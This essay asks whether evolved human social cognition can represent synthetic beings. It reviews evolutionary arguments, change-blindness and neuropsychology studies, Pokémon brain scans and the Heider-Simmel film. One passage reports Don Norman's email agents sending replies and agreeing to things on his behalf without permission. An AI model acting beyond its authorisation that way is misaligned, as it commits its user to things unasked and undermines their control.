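# Can evolved human social cognition represent synthetic beings?

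## The argument and the four claims inside it

Social cognition is the set of processes by which people detect other agents, infer their mental states and decide how to treat them. Someone uses it when they notice that a colleague is annoyed, guess why, and decide to wait until tomorrow to ask about the holiday rota. Sperber and Hirschfeld point out in *Culture, Cognition, and Evolution* that species that live in groups devote an important part of their mental activity to social cognition, because they cooperate and compete with other members of the group.

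These abilities evolved long before anyone built a machine that could reply. A *synthetic being* is an artificial system that has a mind, or that people take to have one; the term does not imply that any such system is conscious. One line of argument concludes that human social cognition cannot represent synthetic beings at all, while experiments in which people behave politely towards computers seem to show that it can. Much of the disagreement comes from treating several different claims as one.

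A *representation* is a state of the mind or brain that stands for a thing or a kind of thing and guides inference and behaviour towards it. It can be wrong. A child who thinks that whales are fish has a representation of whales, which leads her to infer correctly that they swim and live in the sea, but wrongly that they have gills. Having a bad representation of something is different from having none, and the argument below tends to conflate the two.

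Some categories, such as *tram*, are plainly learned. Whether people are born with the category *animal*, or with something that grows into it given a little experience, is a serious scientific question, and a number of psychologists and anthropologists think the answer is yes. Boyer and Barrett, in *Domain Specificity and Intuitive Ontology*, describe an evolved catalogue of broad domains, each with its own principles and its own rules for learning more. Sperber and Hirschfeld (2004), in *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, list six domains for which they think the evidence is strong: interpreting behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, sorting living things, small numbers, faces, the movements of inert objects, and social groups.

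Inherited abilities can still depend on learning. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, describes a range of cases. Human infants avoid a vertical drop even if they have never fallen. Rats inherit a readiness to develop an aversion to whatever food seems to have made them sick, so the food they avoid depends on what they ate. At the far end of the range is reading, which is much too recent for natural selection to have built anything for it. People learn to read by retraining a part of the visual system that already did something similar. Sperber thinks that most inherited mental devices, which he calls modules, are devices for learning. He acknowledges that many cognitive scientists reject his view that the mind consists entirely of modules. The argument about synthetic beings needs only the weaker claim that people inherit some categories and not others.

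### The argument in steps

Call the set of categories of being that humans inherit the *primal representation space*, and each category in it an *entry*. No published source for that phrase has come to light, so the argument in this form is a reconstruction. It goes:

1. Natural selection shapes inherited categories according to what ancestors met, again and again.
2. No human ancestor met a synthetic mind.
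3. So no entry in the primal representation space is for synthetic beings.
4. So human social cognition cannot represent synthetic beings.

The first step is ordinary evolutionary reasoning. In a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) illustrates the principle with fur, which is no great advantage unless the environment reliably exposes the animal to cold. Likewise, a mental category for synthetic beings would have been useless before such beings existed. The second step is hard to dispute, and the third follows from the first two.

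The fourth does not follow from the third. Natural selection gave nobody a hand for playing the piano, and people play the piano. To get from "there is no entry for it" to "social cognition cannot represent it", the argument needs another premise, which usually goes unstated:

- 3a. Social cognition can represent only what has an entry of its own in the primal representation space.

With 3a, the argument is valid. The conclusion then depends on whether 3a is true, and steps 1 to 3 give no reason to believe it is.

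### Four claims

People who find the argument persuasive, and people who find it absurd, often have different conclusions in mind. At least four are in circulation.

The *inheritance claim* is step 3, that natural selection gave humans no category specifically for synthetic beings. To refute it, evidence would have to show that newborns, or people who had never come across a machine, can tell synthetic beings apart from both living creatures and inert objects. Selection would also need to have had enough time to produce this ability. Computers that converse date back only to the 1960s, so the claim is about as secure as a claim of this kind can be.

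The *response claim*, that inherited social mechanisms do not respond to synthetic beings such as robots and chatbots, is much bolder. Reliable evidence that people react socially to even one machine would refute the claim in its general form, and the evidence would be more telling if those people denied that the machine had a mind. Reeves and Nass built a research programme on the opposite idea, which *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) summarises as the proposal that people respond to agents with minimal human-like cues as they would to humans.

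The *learning claim* is that humans cannot acquire a separate category for synthetic beings, however much experience they have of them. It is hard to test because forming a new category and switching between two old ones could produce the same behaviour on any single occasion. Someone who treats a robot partly like a dog and partly like a vacuum cleaner, for example, may be doing either. Good evidence against the claim would be a stable way of treating such systems that is not just how people treat persons, animals or tools, and that lets them draw correct conclusions about a machine they have not met before. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) interprets brain recordings as showing that people keep adjusting their model of an AI's agency rather than applying one fixed category. A defender of the learning claim could accept this as a kind of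 learning and still deny that anyone has a separate category.

The last claim, the *accuracy claim*, is that whatever representation people form of synthetic beings fits them badly. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) summarises a theory by Epley and colleagues that could explain why. On this theory, people understand an unfamiliar entity through the most readily available model, which is their knowledge of humans. If so, they will expect the entity to be humanlike. The predictive part of the accuracy claim can be tested by asking people what a system will do and then checking whether it does it. If people predicted systems nearly as well as they predict other people, that would count against the claim. No such test exists for whether people are right about what a system feels, because there is no agreed way to find out.

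The accuracy claim sounds the most like step 4, but it contradicts that step. Anyone who argues that human cognition distorts people's representations of artificial minds concedes that people have such representations. "Cannot represent" may just be a loose way of saying "cannot represent correctly". In that case, the argument's conclusion is the accuracy claim, which needs different support from what steps 1 to 3 provide.

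### Why a mechanism can respond to what it is not for

A man walking through long grass sees a thin, curved stick by his foot and jumps. If he has a snake detector, it responded to the stick even though selection built it to deal with snakes.

Sperber distinguishes a mental mechanism's *proper domain* from its *actual domain*. The proper domain is what selection shaped the mechanism to process, in this case snakes. Because the mechanism has no direct access to whether something is a snake, it responds to whatever meets certain input conditions, such as a particular shape or way of moving. Everything that meets those conditions makes up the actual domain. Sperber and Hirschfeld argue that the two domains never match perfectly. The mechanism misses some snakes that look like sticks and responds to some sticks that look like snakes.

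Other organisms can exploit the gap. Hover flies are good food for many insect-eating birds, but they have evolved the black and yellow stripes of wasps, and the birds' wasp detectors respond to them as wasps. Humans exploit the gap more than any other species. People make portraits, caricatures and masks because these trigger the mechanism for recognising faces, even though they are not faces. A caricature may even trigger it more effectively than a real face, since the artist exaggerates the features the mechanism responds to.

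Because of this distinction, the response claim does not follow from the inheritance claim. That no ancestor met a synthetic mind is a fact about the proper domains of inherited social mechanisms. Whether those mechanisms respond to synthetic beings depends on their actual domains, which cannot be inferred from their proper domains. For example, people respond to photographs of faces, although no ancestor met one. Answering the question for machines requires identifying the mechanisms' input conditions and checking whether machines meet them.

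Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, draw on developmental research which found that, from infancy, people attribute mental states much more readily to things that have eyes, move as if towards a goal, and respond when someone does something to them. Engineers can build all of these features into a robot, and designers have a strong incentive to, because the features encourage people to treat it as if it had a mind. Schwitzgebel reports that he was sceptical before he saw ASIMO, a small humanoid robot made by Honda, perform at Disneyland. By the end he thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he might rather enjoy shooting his faulty laptop. He and Garza assume that the robot is no more conscious than the laptop.

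There may also be an evolutionary reason for the input conditions to be loose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett's proposal that mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while mistaking a predator for a bush does a lot. Selection would then favour a mechanism that finds too many agents. The proposal is plausible, but it is not direct evidence of how the mechanism evolved. If it is right, inherited social cognition is much more likely to respond too readily than to fail to respond.

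None of this means that every machine gets a response. People can feel too little moral concern for a machine as well as too much. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry that an artificial intelligence with the full mental capacities of a human might attract less concern than it deserved because its casing was ugly or boxy. The response claim could turn out to be true for a system like that, with no eyes, no visible movement and no conversation.

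Context also matters. Sperber describes lecturing in London to some thirty people, all clearly visible, and realising only near the end that the man in the second row was his Paris dentist. His face recognition was working, but he had no reason to expect the dentist there. Similarly, if people in a study fail to react socially to a machine, the result may reflect what they expected in that room much more than what their social mechanisms can process.

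### Does the argument prove too much?

People can represent cars and viruses, even though neither has an entry in the primal representation space. They stay on the pavement to avoid cars and wash their hands to remove viruses. The lack of an inherited category therefore doesn't make representation impossible. So a general version of 3a, covering all of human thought, is false, and an argument about synthetic beings can't rely on it.

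A defender can fairly reply that the argument was about *social* cognition. Understanding cars and viruses doesn't require mind-reading, so general learning can handle them without the mechanisms we use to understand other people. Those mechanisms may be closed in a way that general learning is not. Some mental processes are unaffected by what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. If social cognition worked like that, a person could have an engineer's knowledge of language models, and none of it would reach the mechanisms she uses to understand minds.

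But social cognition takes in new categories all the time. People learn the faces of their acquaintances and the kinds of people in their society. Sperber and Hirschfeld describe experiments in which children hear about a baby raised by parents of a different group. South Asian children expected a Brahmin child to grow up Brahmin even in a family of Untouchables. Early humans had no Brahmins, so the children seem to have inherited a readiness to sort people into groups with a hidden, inborn nature, and learned from their society which groups there were. Among the Vezo of Madagascar, the public doctrine is that experience, not birth, makes someone a Vezo. Vezo children followed this doctrine when the adoptive parents came from a closely related neighbouring group, but went against it when the parents came from a more distant one. The mechanism has strong biases of its own, but experience can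 partly redirect it.

Similarly, people can represent animals that no one has met, such as dinosaurs, which died out long before there were humans, and dragons, which never existed. Sperber and Hirschfeld attribute this to the inherited mechanism for living kinds, which can build representations from words and pictures as well as from encounters.

A defender can reply that Brahmins are people and dragons are a sort of animal, so both new categories fit under existing entries, while no one has shown that synthetic beings fit under any. This is a good reply, but it gives up 3a as originally stated. The premise now requires only a broad enough entry, not a dedicated one. Since step 3 rules out only a dedicated entry, it is no longer enough to support the conclusion. The argument now depends on how broad the inherited entries are.

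### Perhaps the entry is "agent"

Natural selection acts on what organisms do. An ancestor who froze when something moved in the reeds did better than one who didn't, whatever either thought it was made of. Selection therefore can't favor a more precise definition of the thing unless that definition changes how the organism reacts.

People might have inherited either of two categories. The broader one covers anything that pursues goals and responds to what others do. The narrower one also requires that the thing be alive, made of flesh, or conscious. Until very recently, only animals and people met the first description in any rich way, and they met the second as well. An ancestor with the broader category would therefore have behaved exactly like one with the narrower category in every encounter, so selection could not have favored the narrower category for any benefit it brought. If checking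 the extra condition took any time or energy, selection would have favored the broader one. The fur-coat principle therefore counts against the argument it seemed to support. If the absence of synthetic minds explains why people inherit no category for them, it explains equally well why people inherit no rule for excluding them.

So the relevant entry may be *agent*, with no mention of consciousness or material. Synthetic beings that behave like agents would then fall under it, as dragons fall under *animal*.

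This is a hypothesis about what the inherited category contains, and other hypotheses would fit the same behaviour. The category might rely on cues that in practice only bodies supply, such as skin, warmth or the gait of a living animal, none of which a text window has. It might also be tuned to humans in particular. Yudkowsky thinks that people evolved to understand other humans by putting themselves in the other's place, which works because the two are alike. But our ancestors also had to deal with predators and prey, and Freire and colleagues point out that attributing intentions to other animals would have helped to predict behaviour and detect threats. A system that has to cover both humans and other animals is already fairly broad.

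The proper domain is also less clear than it was with snakes. If selection shaped the mechanism to deal with agents in general, a machine that plans and acts belongs to its proper domain, and the response is not a mistake. If selection shaped it to deal with animals and people, the machine falls outside that domain, like the masks and the hover flies. Evolutionary history doesn't show which reading is right, because the cases that would distinguish them did not arise. The mechanism responds on both readings, but they differ over whether the response is an error, which is a question for the accuracy claim.

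An inherited category for agents also would not cover everything that people might want to represent about a synthetic being. Research on how people perceive minds often uses two dimensions, which Freire and colleagues set out. *Agency* is the capacity to plan and act, including self-control and communication. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, such as to feel pain, pleasure or hunger. Someone can think a chess program has a lot of agency but no experience. An inherited category for agents would explain why people treat a machine as having aims. It would not explain whether they also think it has feelings, which matters most to whether they think they can wrong it.

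### What those who state the premises conclude

Several authors state premises very close to steps 1 and 2. None of the three whose work comes nearest goes on to step 4.

Yudkowsky comes closest to the argument as written. In the world of human ancestors, he writes, every powerful intelligence anyone met was another human. He also explains why people could understand others by consulting themselves. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and each gene is independently present in half the population, only 1 in 1,024 individuals will have all ten. Selection can build very little on an adaptation that almost nobody has in working order, so complex adaptations have to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. People therefore share their basic mental equipment, which makes a person's own mind a decent model of someone else's.

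Evolved human social cognition is a poor model of anything outside the species. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, on which humanity is a tiny circle, and he suggests that two designs for an artificial intelligence might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. He concludes that people *anthropomorphise*: they attribute human characteristics, especially mental ones, to things that are not human, and so predict them badly. His example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, which implies that a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find her attractive. The website If Anyone Builds It also describes the opposite error, *mechanomorphism*, the assumption that an artificial system must behave like a stereotypical mindless machine.

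That is the accuracy claim. Yudkowsky denies the response claim, since he thinks people respond to artificial minds far too readily. He also doesn't hold a strict form of the learning claim. He advises anyone who wants to anthropomorphise less to study evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, because early biologists kept predicting what evolution would do by putting themselves in its place, and the field started to clear out the resulting nonsense in the late 1960s. People got better at thinking about a mindless process that designs things, but they needed a long time and equations to do it, so it is unclear whether their *social* cognition changed or they learned to work around it.

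Schwitzgebel and Garza apply the same premise to morality. Intuitive physics works well for throwing stones and loading baskets but fails completely for the very small and the very fast. Intuitive ethics, they argue, developed where humans were the only species with human-level reasoning, so it may fail in the same way when people apply it to artificial minds. One of their examples is a being that splits into a million copies on 1 November, collects a million unemployment benefits, votes a million times the next day, and merges back into one on 3 November. They expect ordinary moral judgement to give wrong, contradictory or unstable answers about such cases. They add that ethics may lack the kind of good theories that correct intuition in physics, because people test ethical theories partly against the intuitions in doubt.

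This is the accuracy claim again, applied to moral judgement. It is in one way more worrying than Yudkowsky's version, because it is unclear what would count as the correction. But the paper as a whole assumes that people can learn, and it relies heavily on their ability to represent synthetic beings. Its main thesis is that some possible artificial intelligences would deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans, and readers have to grasp what such a being would be in order to assess that thesis. The authors credit science fiction with teaching its audience that what matters is how a being thinks, feels and deals with others, not what it is made of. They also allow that moral judgement might be unsettled for a time and then settle into something coherent.

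The cognitive scientist Don Norman's argument in *Beyond Human Categories* relies little on what human ancestors encountered. He argues that generative AI developed through a process quite unlike biological evolution, and that it is a specialist in everything and therefore also a generalist, which no human is. He thinks it fits none of the existing categories for people and animals, and that whether it is conscious or has empathy are the wrong questions to ask about it. This resembles step 4, but Norman concludes that people need new categories, which would be a pointless recommendation if nobody could acquire any. He suggests thinking of AI as one part of a system of distributed cognition, in which thinking takes place across people, tools and institutions as well as inside individual heads.

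The argument's defenders could use one of Norman's predictions, that people are unlikely ever to feel empathy for this new category of beings. Schwitzgebel's reluctance to shoot ASIMO counts against that prediction, though it is only one anecdote. Norman's own essay also counts slightly against it. He describes setting up software agents to sort his email and draft replies, then finding that they had also sent the replies and agreed to things on his behalf. He shut them down, then insisted that "killed" was the right word and that he had murdered them.

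## Animals, vehicles, letters and Pokémon: inherited and learned categories in the brain

The argument about synthetic beings assumes that people inherit some categories of being and lack others. *Animal* is the best candidate for an inherited category, because ancestors who were slow to notice predators or prey left fewer descendants. Nobody inherits the categories *car* or *letter of the alphabet*, so they show what a brain can do without an inherited category.

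### Elephants and minivans

In *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) proposed the *animate monitoring hypothesis*, which holds that human attention keeps returning to animals and people, whatever the viewer is doing. Animals need repeated checking because, unlike trees, they can change direction in a fraction of a second.

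Their experiments relied on *change blindness*, the tendency to miss even large changes in a picture when something briefly interrupts the view. A student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw a photograph for a quarter of a second, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the same photograph with one object missing or facing the other way, then another blank. The cycle repeated until the student clicked to say whether anything was changing. Nothing changed in a third of the trials. Nobody told the students to look for animals. The researchers reasoned that people find a change sooner in something they are already watching.

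In the first experiment, 30 students looked for changes in 70 photographs. The object that changed was a person, an animal, a plant, a movable artefact such as a stapler, or a fixed one such as a windmill. Students caught 90% of changes to people and animals, taking 3.0 seconds on average, and 65% of changes to everything else, taking 4.8 seconds. A repeat with 38 new students gave almost the same figures.

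But people might have learned to do this rather than inherited it, so New and colleagues ran a further experiment with vehicles, using 38 students and 96 photographs. Vehicles move under their own power, as animals do, and a pedestrian who fails to monitor them may die. The students had been monitoring vehicles since childhood, while animals hardly mattered to their daily lives. If attention goes to whatever experience has shown to be important, the students should have attended to vehicles much more than to animals.

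Students caught 89% of the changes to animals but only 63% of the changes to vehicles, and they took about a second longer to find the vehicles. In one pair of photographs with similar backgrounds, every student noticed a small elephant that was hard to make out, but only 72% noticed a bright red minivan. Students found changes to walking animals and people no faster than changes to sitting ones.

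New and colleagues had a second argument against the expertise explanation. The students had spent far more of their lives looking at people than at any other species, yet they noticed changes to people no faster than changes to animals, and were more accurate with people in only two of the three experiments.

Students did find changes to vehicles slightly faster than changes to lampposts or keys, which could be a modest effect of learning. New and colleagues also suggest that vehicles may weakly trigger the mechanism for animals, because people drive them and their movements respond to what is around them. In that case vehicles would fall just inside the mechanism's actual domain.

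If this is all correct, it gives some support to the view that inherited mechanisms resist new categories, because a lifetime of seeing traffic had little effect on how this mechanism responds to cars.

### The animals or the photographs?

The animals might have been easy to find because of where they stood in the photographs. Someone who photographs an elephant usually waits for a clear view of it, while a lamppost tends to get into the picture along with the rest of the street. New and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking other students to rate how busy and how interesting each background was, and the ratings did not explain the result. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, tested this more directly by keeping the scene and swapping the object.

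They first showed the same 96 photographs to 56 people online and found the same large advantage for animals. For a second group, they pasted an artefact over each animal, replacing a dog with a pram, for example, and a fish with an anchor. For a third, they pasted in a different animal, to check whether the editing itself made a difference. They left the photographs that originally featured artefacts unchanged.

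| What changed in the 24 animal photographs | Average time to find it | Average time in the original artefact photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The original animal | 2.66 s | 4.24 s |
| An artefact in its place | 2.72 s | 4.15 s |
| A different animal in its place | 2.75 s | 4.21 s |

If attention favoured animals, people should have taken much longer to find the pram than the dog. They took about the same time.

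Hagen and Laeng also built artificial scenes, each with about ten animals and ten artefacts standing on a lawn. In one version, people found changes to animals faster than changes to artefacts (3.18 seconds versus 3.40). The other version kept the same scenes but put an artefact in place of each changing animal and an animal in place of each changing artefact. People then found changes to artefacts faster (3.07 seconds versus 3.35). Across the two versions, whether the object was an animal made no difference to how quickly people found the change.

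The photograph experiment has some weaknesses. Hagen and Laeng could not replace the artefacts with animals, because many of the artefacts were on roofs or walls, or were the size of a silo. The pasted artefacts also looked less natural in their scenes, and things that look out of place attract attention. When Hagen and Laeng looked only at the artefacts that people thought fitted in, these took 3.20 seconds to find, against 3.01 for the animals they had replaced. That difference was not statistically significant, but there were only eight such pictures, and the margin of error allows for an animal advantage of nearly 0.6 seconds. The result is therefore compatible with a modest advantage for animals, but not with the advantage of a second and a half that the unaltered photographs seem to show.

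The two teams also disagree about what happens when people can't easily tell what they are looking at. New and colleagues turned their first set of photographs upside down for one group and blurred them for another. Both changes removed the speed advantage for animals, which suggested that the advantage depended on recognising them as animals. Hagen and Laeng did the same to the larger set, and the advantage remained. They write as if New and colleagues had never tried this with the larger set, but New and colleagues' supplement reports an upside-down version with 31 students, which also found an advantage, though a smaller one. New and colleagues say that people can still recognise some animals upside down. That is true, but it means their hypothesis can accommodate either result, so the test can't settle much.

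Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Chasing Animals With Split Attention* reports experiments in which people tracked several moving pictures at once. The effects were much smaller than those New and colleagues had found, and there was no benefit to tracking performance. Loucks, Reise and colleagues (2023), in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, compared round and elongated animals with round and elongated tools, so that people could not tell the two apart by overall shape. People still detected the animals faster.

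Loucks and colleagues also tested which animals people find faster than objects. They showed 53 students an animal and an object, then asked them to find one of the two among four new pictures. The students found mammals, including an armadillo and an okapi, faster than objects such as a staple remover, but they found crabs, geckos and centipedes no faster than the objects. In a later experiment with pictures that appeared without warning, people noticed birds and reptiles about as often as mammals, so the boundary may not be exactly at mammals. If people do inherit a category here, it may still be narrower than *animal*, and perhaps closer to *creature somewhat like us*. The more the category depends on resemblance to humans, the fewer machines will fall under it.

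The evidence for an inherited preference for animals is therefore weaker than the original paper suggested, and the photographs probably explain most of the original result. This still doesn't show that humans can't represent synthetic beings. If Hagen and Laeng's results generalise, then attention, at least, handles animals well without any special provision for them.

### Losing animals and keeping tools

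Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence. In the 1980s, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied four people who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. According to *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*, these patients had trouble identifying living things and foods by sight and understanding the words for them, but had no such trouble with inanimate objects.

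Other patients have the reverse problem: they know about animals but have lost their knowledge of artefacts. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a *double dissociation*, and it is good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge depend on at least partly separate parts of the brain. Patients who lose their knowledge of living things would not be enough to show this, because living things might simply be harder. A horse looks more like a donkey than a hammer looks like a teapot, so a damaged brain might fail on the animals first. But that would not explain why some patients lose artefacts instead.

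The kind of concept a patient loses also varies with the location of the brain damage. *The emergence of semantic categorization in early visual processing* summarises work by Tranel and colleagues on patients who could not retrieve particular kinds of concept. Those who had trouble with persons had damage extending to the tip of the right temporal lobe. Those who had trouble with animals often had damage further back, on the inner and lower surfaces of the right hemisphere. Those who had trouble with tools had damage on the left side, where the occipital, temporal and parietal lobes meet.

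None of this shows that the separation is inherited, because a double dissociation in adults shows only how their brains are organised now. Some people lose the ability to read after a stroke but can still speak, and even write, yet humans certainly did not evolve a separate system for reading.

Warrington and Shallice proposed that the brain sorts knowledge by type of information rather than by category, with one store for sensory information and another for information about use. People tell a leopard from a cheetah by fine differences in colour, shape and texture, but tell a hammer from a screwdriver mainly by what each is for. Damage to the sensory store would therefore impair knowledge of living things much more than knowledge of tools, and damage to the other store would do the opposite. On this account, the brain needs no dedicated system for the category *animal*.

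In 1998 Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued that the brain evolved to sort things by category. Ancestors who quickly recognised predators and edible plants had an advantage, they proposed, so natural selection produced specialised mechanisms for recognising them. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes the later version of their theory, in which the brain has innate networks for animals, plants and artefacts.

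Their best evidence is that some patients lose knowledge of animals but keep knowledge of plants, or the reverse. The simple form of the sensory account does not predict this, since people recognise both largely by how they look. The position paper accepts that the distinction is real, though it also sees much merit in accounts that start from experience. A defender of the sensory account can reply that colour matters more for fruit and movement more for animals, so finer divisions among the senses would explain the finer divisions among the patients. That reply is reasonable, but the more finely the theory divides the senses, the harder it becomes to distinguish from a theory about categories.

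*In the Absence of Animacy* describes a third kind of explanation, in which knowledge forms a single network of features without either division. On these accounts, category effects arise from how features are distributed within each category. Animals share many features, such as eyes, legs and breathing. Damage to the network could therefore affect animals and tools differently even if no part of it was specialized for either category.

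*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared how the brains of sighted and blind people respond to words for animals and for places. Part of the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, responded more to the animal words in both groups. So this preference does not come from having seen animals. It still might not be inherited, since blind people also learn about animals through conversation and touch.

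Researchers have not settled where the division between animals and artefacts comes from, but the evidence from patients does show that adult brains treat the two differently. Any account of how people think about robots has to include this difference, because a robot is an artefact that behaves in some ways like an animal.

### Reading

Nobody disputes that reading is learned, since writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a system for it. Yet in people who can read, a particular part of the visual cortex responds strongly to written words, and it is in nearly the same place across readers.

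The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this with their *neuronal recycling hypothesis*. They suggest that evolution gives the infant brain a structure that limits what each region can do. People can learn a cultural invention such as writing only if some brain region has an existing function close enough to the new one and is flexible enough to change. Learning then converts part of that region to the new use. Traces of the old function remain and can make some things harder to learn.

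One apparent trace is that children confuse *b* and *d*. It usually helps to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, because a tiger is equally dangerous facing left or right. A child learning to read has to stop doing this for letters, which takes a while.

Two comparisons support the view that experience creates the reading region. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* notes that literate people have a specialised region for text, which illiterate people lack. It also describes experiments in which young monkeys learned to tell human symbols apart and developed regions that responded specifically to them, again in predictable places. Monkeys have no writing, so they can't have inherited a region for it. Janini and Konkle (2019), in *A Pokémon-sized window into the human brain*, add that adult monkeys given the same training did not develop such regions.

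Recycling could support either side of the argument about synthetic beings. It shows that people can acquire categories that evolution never supplied. But if each new category has to take over a brain region with a suitable earlier function, some categories may have no suitable region. Someone could argue that synthetic beings are one such category, but they would have to explain why the regions that deal with people and animals aren't suitable.

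### The Pokémon players

Pokémon, unlike letters, are creatures of a sort. They are the characters in a Nintendo game that many children of the 1990s played for hours a day on a small handheld screen, and the game rewards players for telling hundreds of similar figures apart. Gomez, Barnett and Grill-Spector (2019), in *Extensive childhood experience with Pokémon suggests eccentricity drives organization of visual cortex*, realised that these children had in effect taken part in an experiment that researchers could not ethically have run.

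They found 11 adults who had started playing between the ages of five and eight and had returned to the game as adults. Stanford, where the team worked, reports that two of the 11 were Gomez and Barnett themselves. They compared this group with 11 adults who had never played. Everyone saw pictures of Pokémon, faces, bodies, animals, cartoons, invented words, cars and corridors while a scanner measured activity across the brain.

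Gomez and colleagues considered several possible outcomes. Pokémon might produce no consistent response. Players' brains might respond to them much as they do to animals, because Pokémon have faces and limbs. They might respond as they do to faces, because players have learned to tell Pokémon apart, as people do with faces. Or Pokémon might produce a pattern of their own.

In the players, different sets of Pokémon pictures led to similar patterns of brain activity, with an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.10 in the non-players. The players' patterns for Pokémon were also clearly different from their patterns for faces, bodies and animals. All 11 players had an area that responded more to Pokémon than to the other pictures, while most of the non-players had almost no such area. Pictures of places from the game instead activated the region that responds to places in general, so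 the players were not just reacting to anything that reminded them of the game.

The area was in the occipitotemporal sulcus, a groove on the underside of the brain, slightly farther from the brain's midline than the region for faces. According to TheScienceBreaker's *Gotta recognize em all*, the same area responded mostly to animals and words in the non-players.

Gomez and colleagues compared four explanations for this location. Each links a property of what people see to a position between the inner and outer sides of this part of the brain. Curved things tend to produce responses further out than straight-edged ones, animate things further out than inanimate ones, and small things further out than large ones. The fourth property is *retinal eccentricity*, which is how far an image falls from the centre of gaze. Images in the centre of gaze produce responses further out, and images that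 extend to the edges of vision produce responses further in.

The Pokémon area was further out than the one for faces, and of the four explanations, only eccentricity predicted this. A Pokémon on a handheld screen is tiny and a child looks straight at it, which would put the area further out. Pokémon from the original game also consist of square pixels, and people rate them as less animate than faces. Both of these facts would have put the area further in.

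Janini and Konkle describe this evidence as indirect, as the original authors do. A direct test would require raising two groups of children with two different kinds of object, seen at two different sizes. Janini and Konkle also point to monkeys that learned three sets of shapes, all seen in the same part of the visual field, and developed a separate brain area for each set, which suggests that shape matters too. *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex* (Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study from Gomez's own laboratory, found a region for limbs that favours the edges of vision, although the theory predicted that a region in that location would favour the centre.

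Still, some of the layout appears to be present at birth. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* reports scans of two newborn monkeys that had hardly seen anything. Their visual cortex was already organised from the centre of the visual field to its edge, in a way that predicted the map found in the same animals when they were older. Primates may inherit largely a map of the visual field in this part of the brain, on which experience then places the categories. If so, finding an "animal area" in the same place in many people would not show that evolution put it there, because a learned category can also have a reliable location.

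It is less clear how much depends on starting young. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a new representation of this kind requires extensive experience from childhood. Their study can't show that, because it had no group who took up Pokémon as adults. In *Beyond Shape*, Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009) trained adults to recognise individual Ziggerins, a set of invented objects, and activity increased in a part of the right fusiform gyrus. Gomez and colleagues reply that the effects of adult training appear in different places in different people. That is a real difference in where the learning shows up, but it doesn't mean that adults can't learn.

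### Seeing a kind and knowing what it wants

This evidence does not weaken the inheritance claim. It does not suggest that people inherit a category for synthetic beings, and since they don't appear to inherit one for cars or letters, it would be very odd if they did. The evidence does remove one reason for believing the learning claim, the idea that a brain can't form a separate category unless evolution supplied it. Pokémon players formed a separate category for Pokémon, which did not simply merge with their categories for animals and faces.

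But the learning claim is about social cognition, and the Pokémon area is in the visual cortex. Gomez and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have found a new module like the one for faces. They allow that the response may include some of what players know about the characters, such as where they live, and leave that question to other studies. They did not ask whether players use this area to work out what a Pokémon wants or to judge whether hurting one would be wrong.

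A social category would have to affect what people expect a thing to do, what they think it knows, and how they believe they should treat it. A visual category can exist without any of these effects. Fluent readers have a brain region that responds to words, but they don't attribute intentions to letters. Players may have a separate visual category for Pokémon and still understand their behaviour by thinking of them as pets.

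## Moving shapes and faceless objects: what sets off the perception of an agent

People will see an agent in things that look much less like a creature than a Pokémon does. The classic demonstration used bits of cardboard.

### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and shut like a door. The triangles collided repeatedly until the small one stopped moving. Meanwhile the disc went into the rectangle, and then the large triangle went in after it. At the end the small triangle and the disc left the screen, and the large triangle struck the walls of the rectangle until they broke. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their summary of the film because they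 thought a purely geometrical one would be too hard to understand.

A first group of 34 students received only the instruction to write down what happened. One student gave an almost entirely geometrical account, though she eventually called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man had arranged to meet a girl, and she turned up with another man.

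A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers show how much viewers agree but not whether they see people unprompted. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 27 called the disc timid or dependent. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, while one student saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. Heider and Simmel thought viewers judged the large triangle badly because of the way it moved, since it went on hitting the small triangle after the small one had stopped. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two again described human actions, although their stories varied much more. This group was also asked what kind of person each shape was, which must have encouraged them to describe human actions.

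The students who watched Heider and Simmel's film presumably didn't believe that the triangles were alive, but they described them as people anyway. This would make sense if the mechanism for understanding agents responds to certain movements regardless of what the viewer believes. But the students may also have told a story because it was a convenient way to describe the film, which Heider and Simmel had planned to contain a fight.

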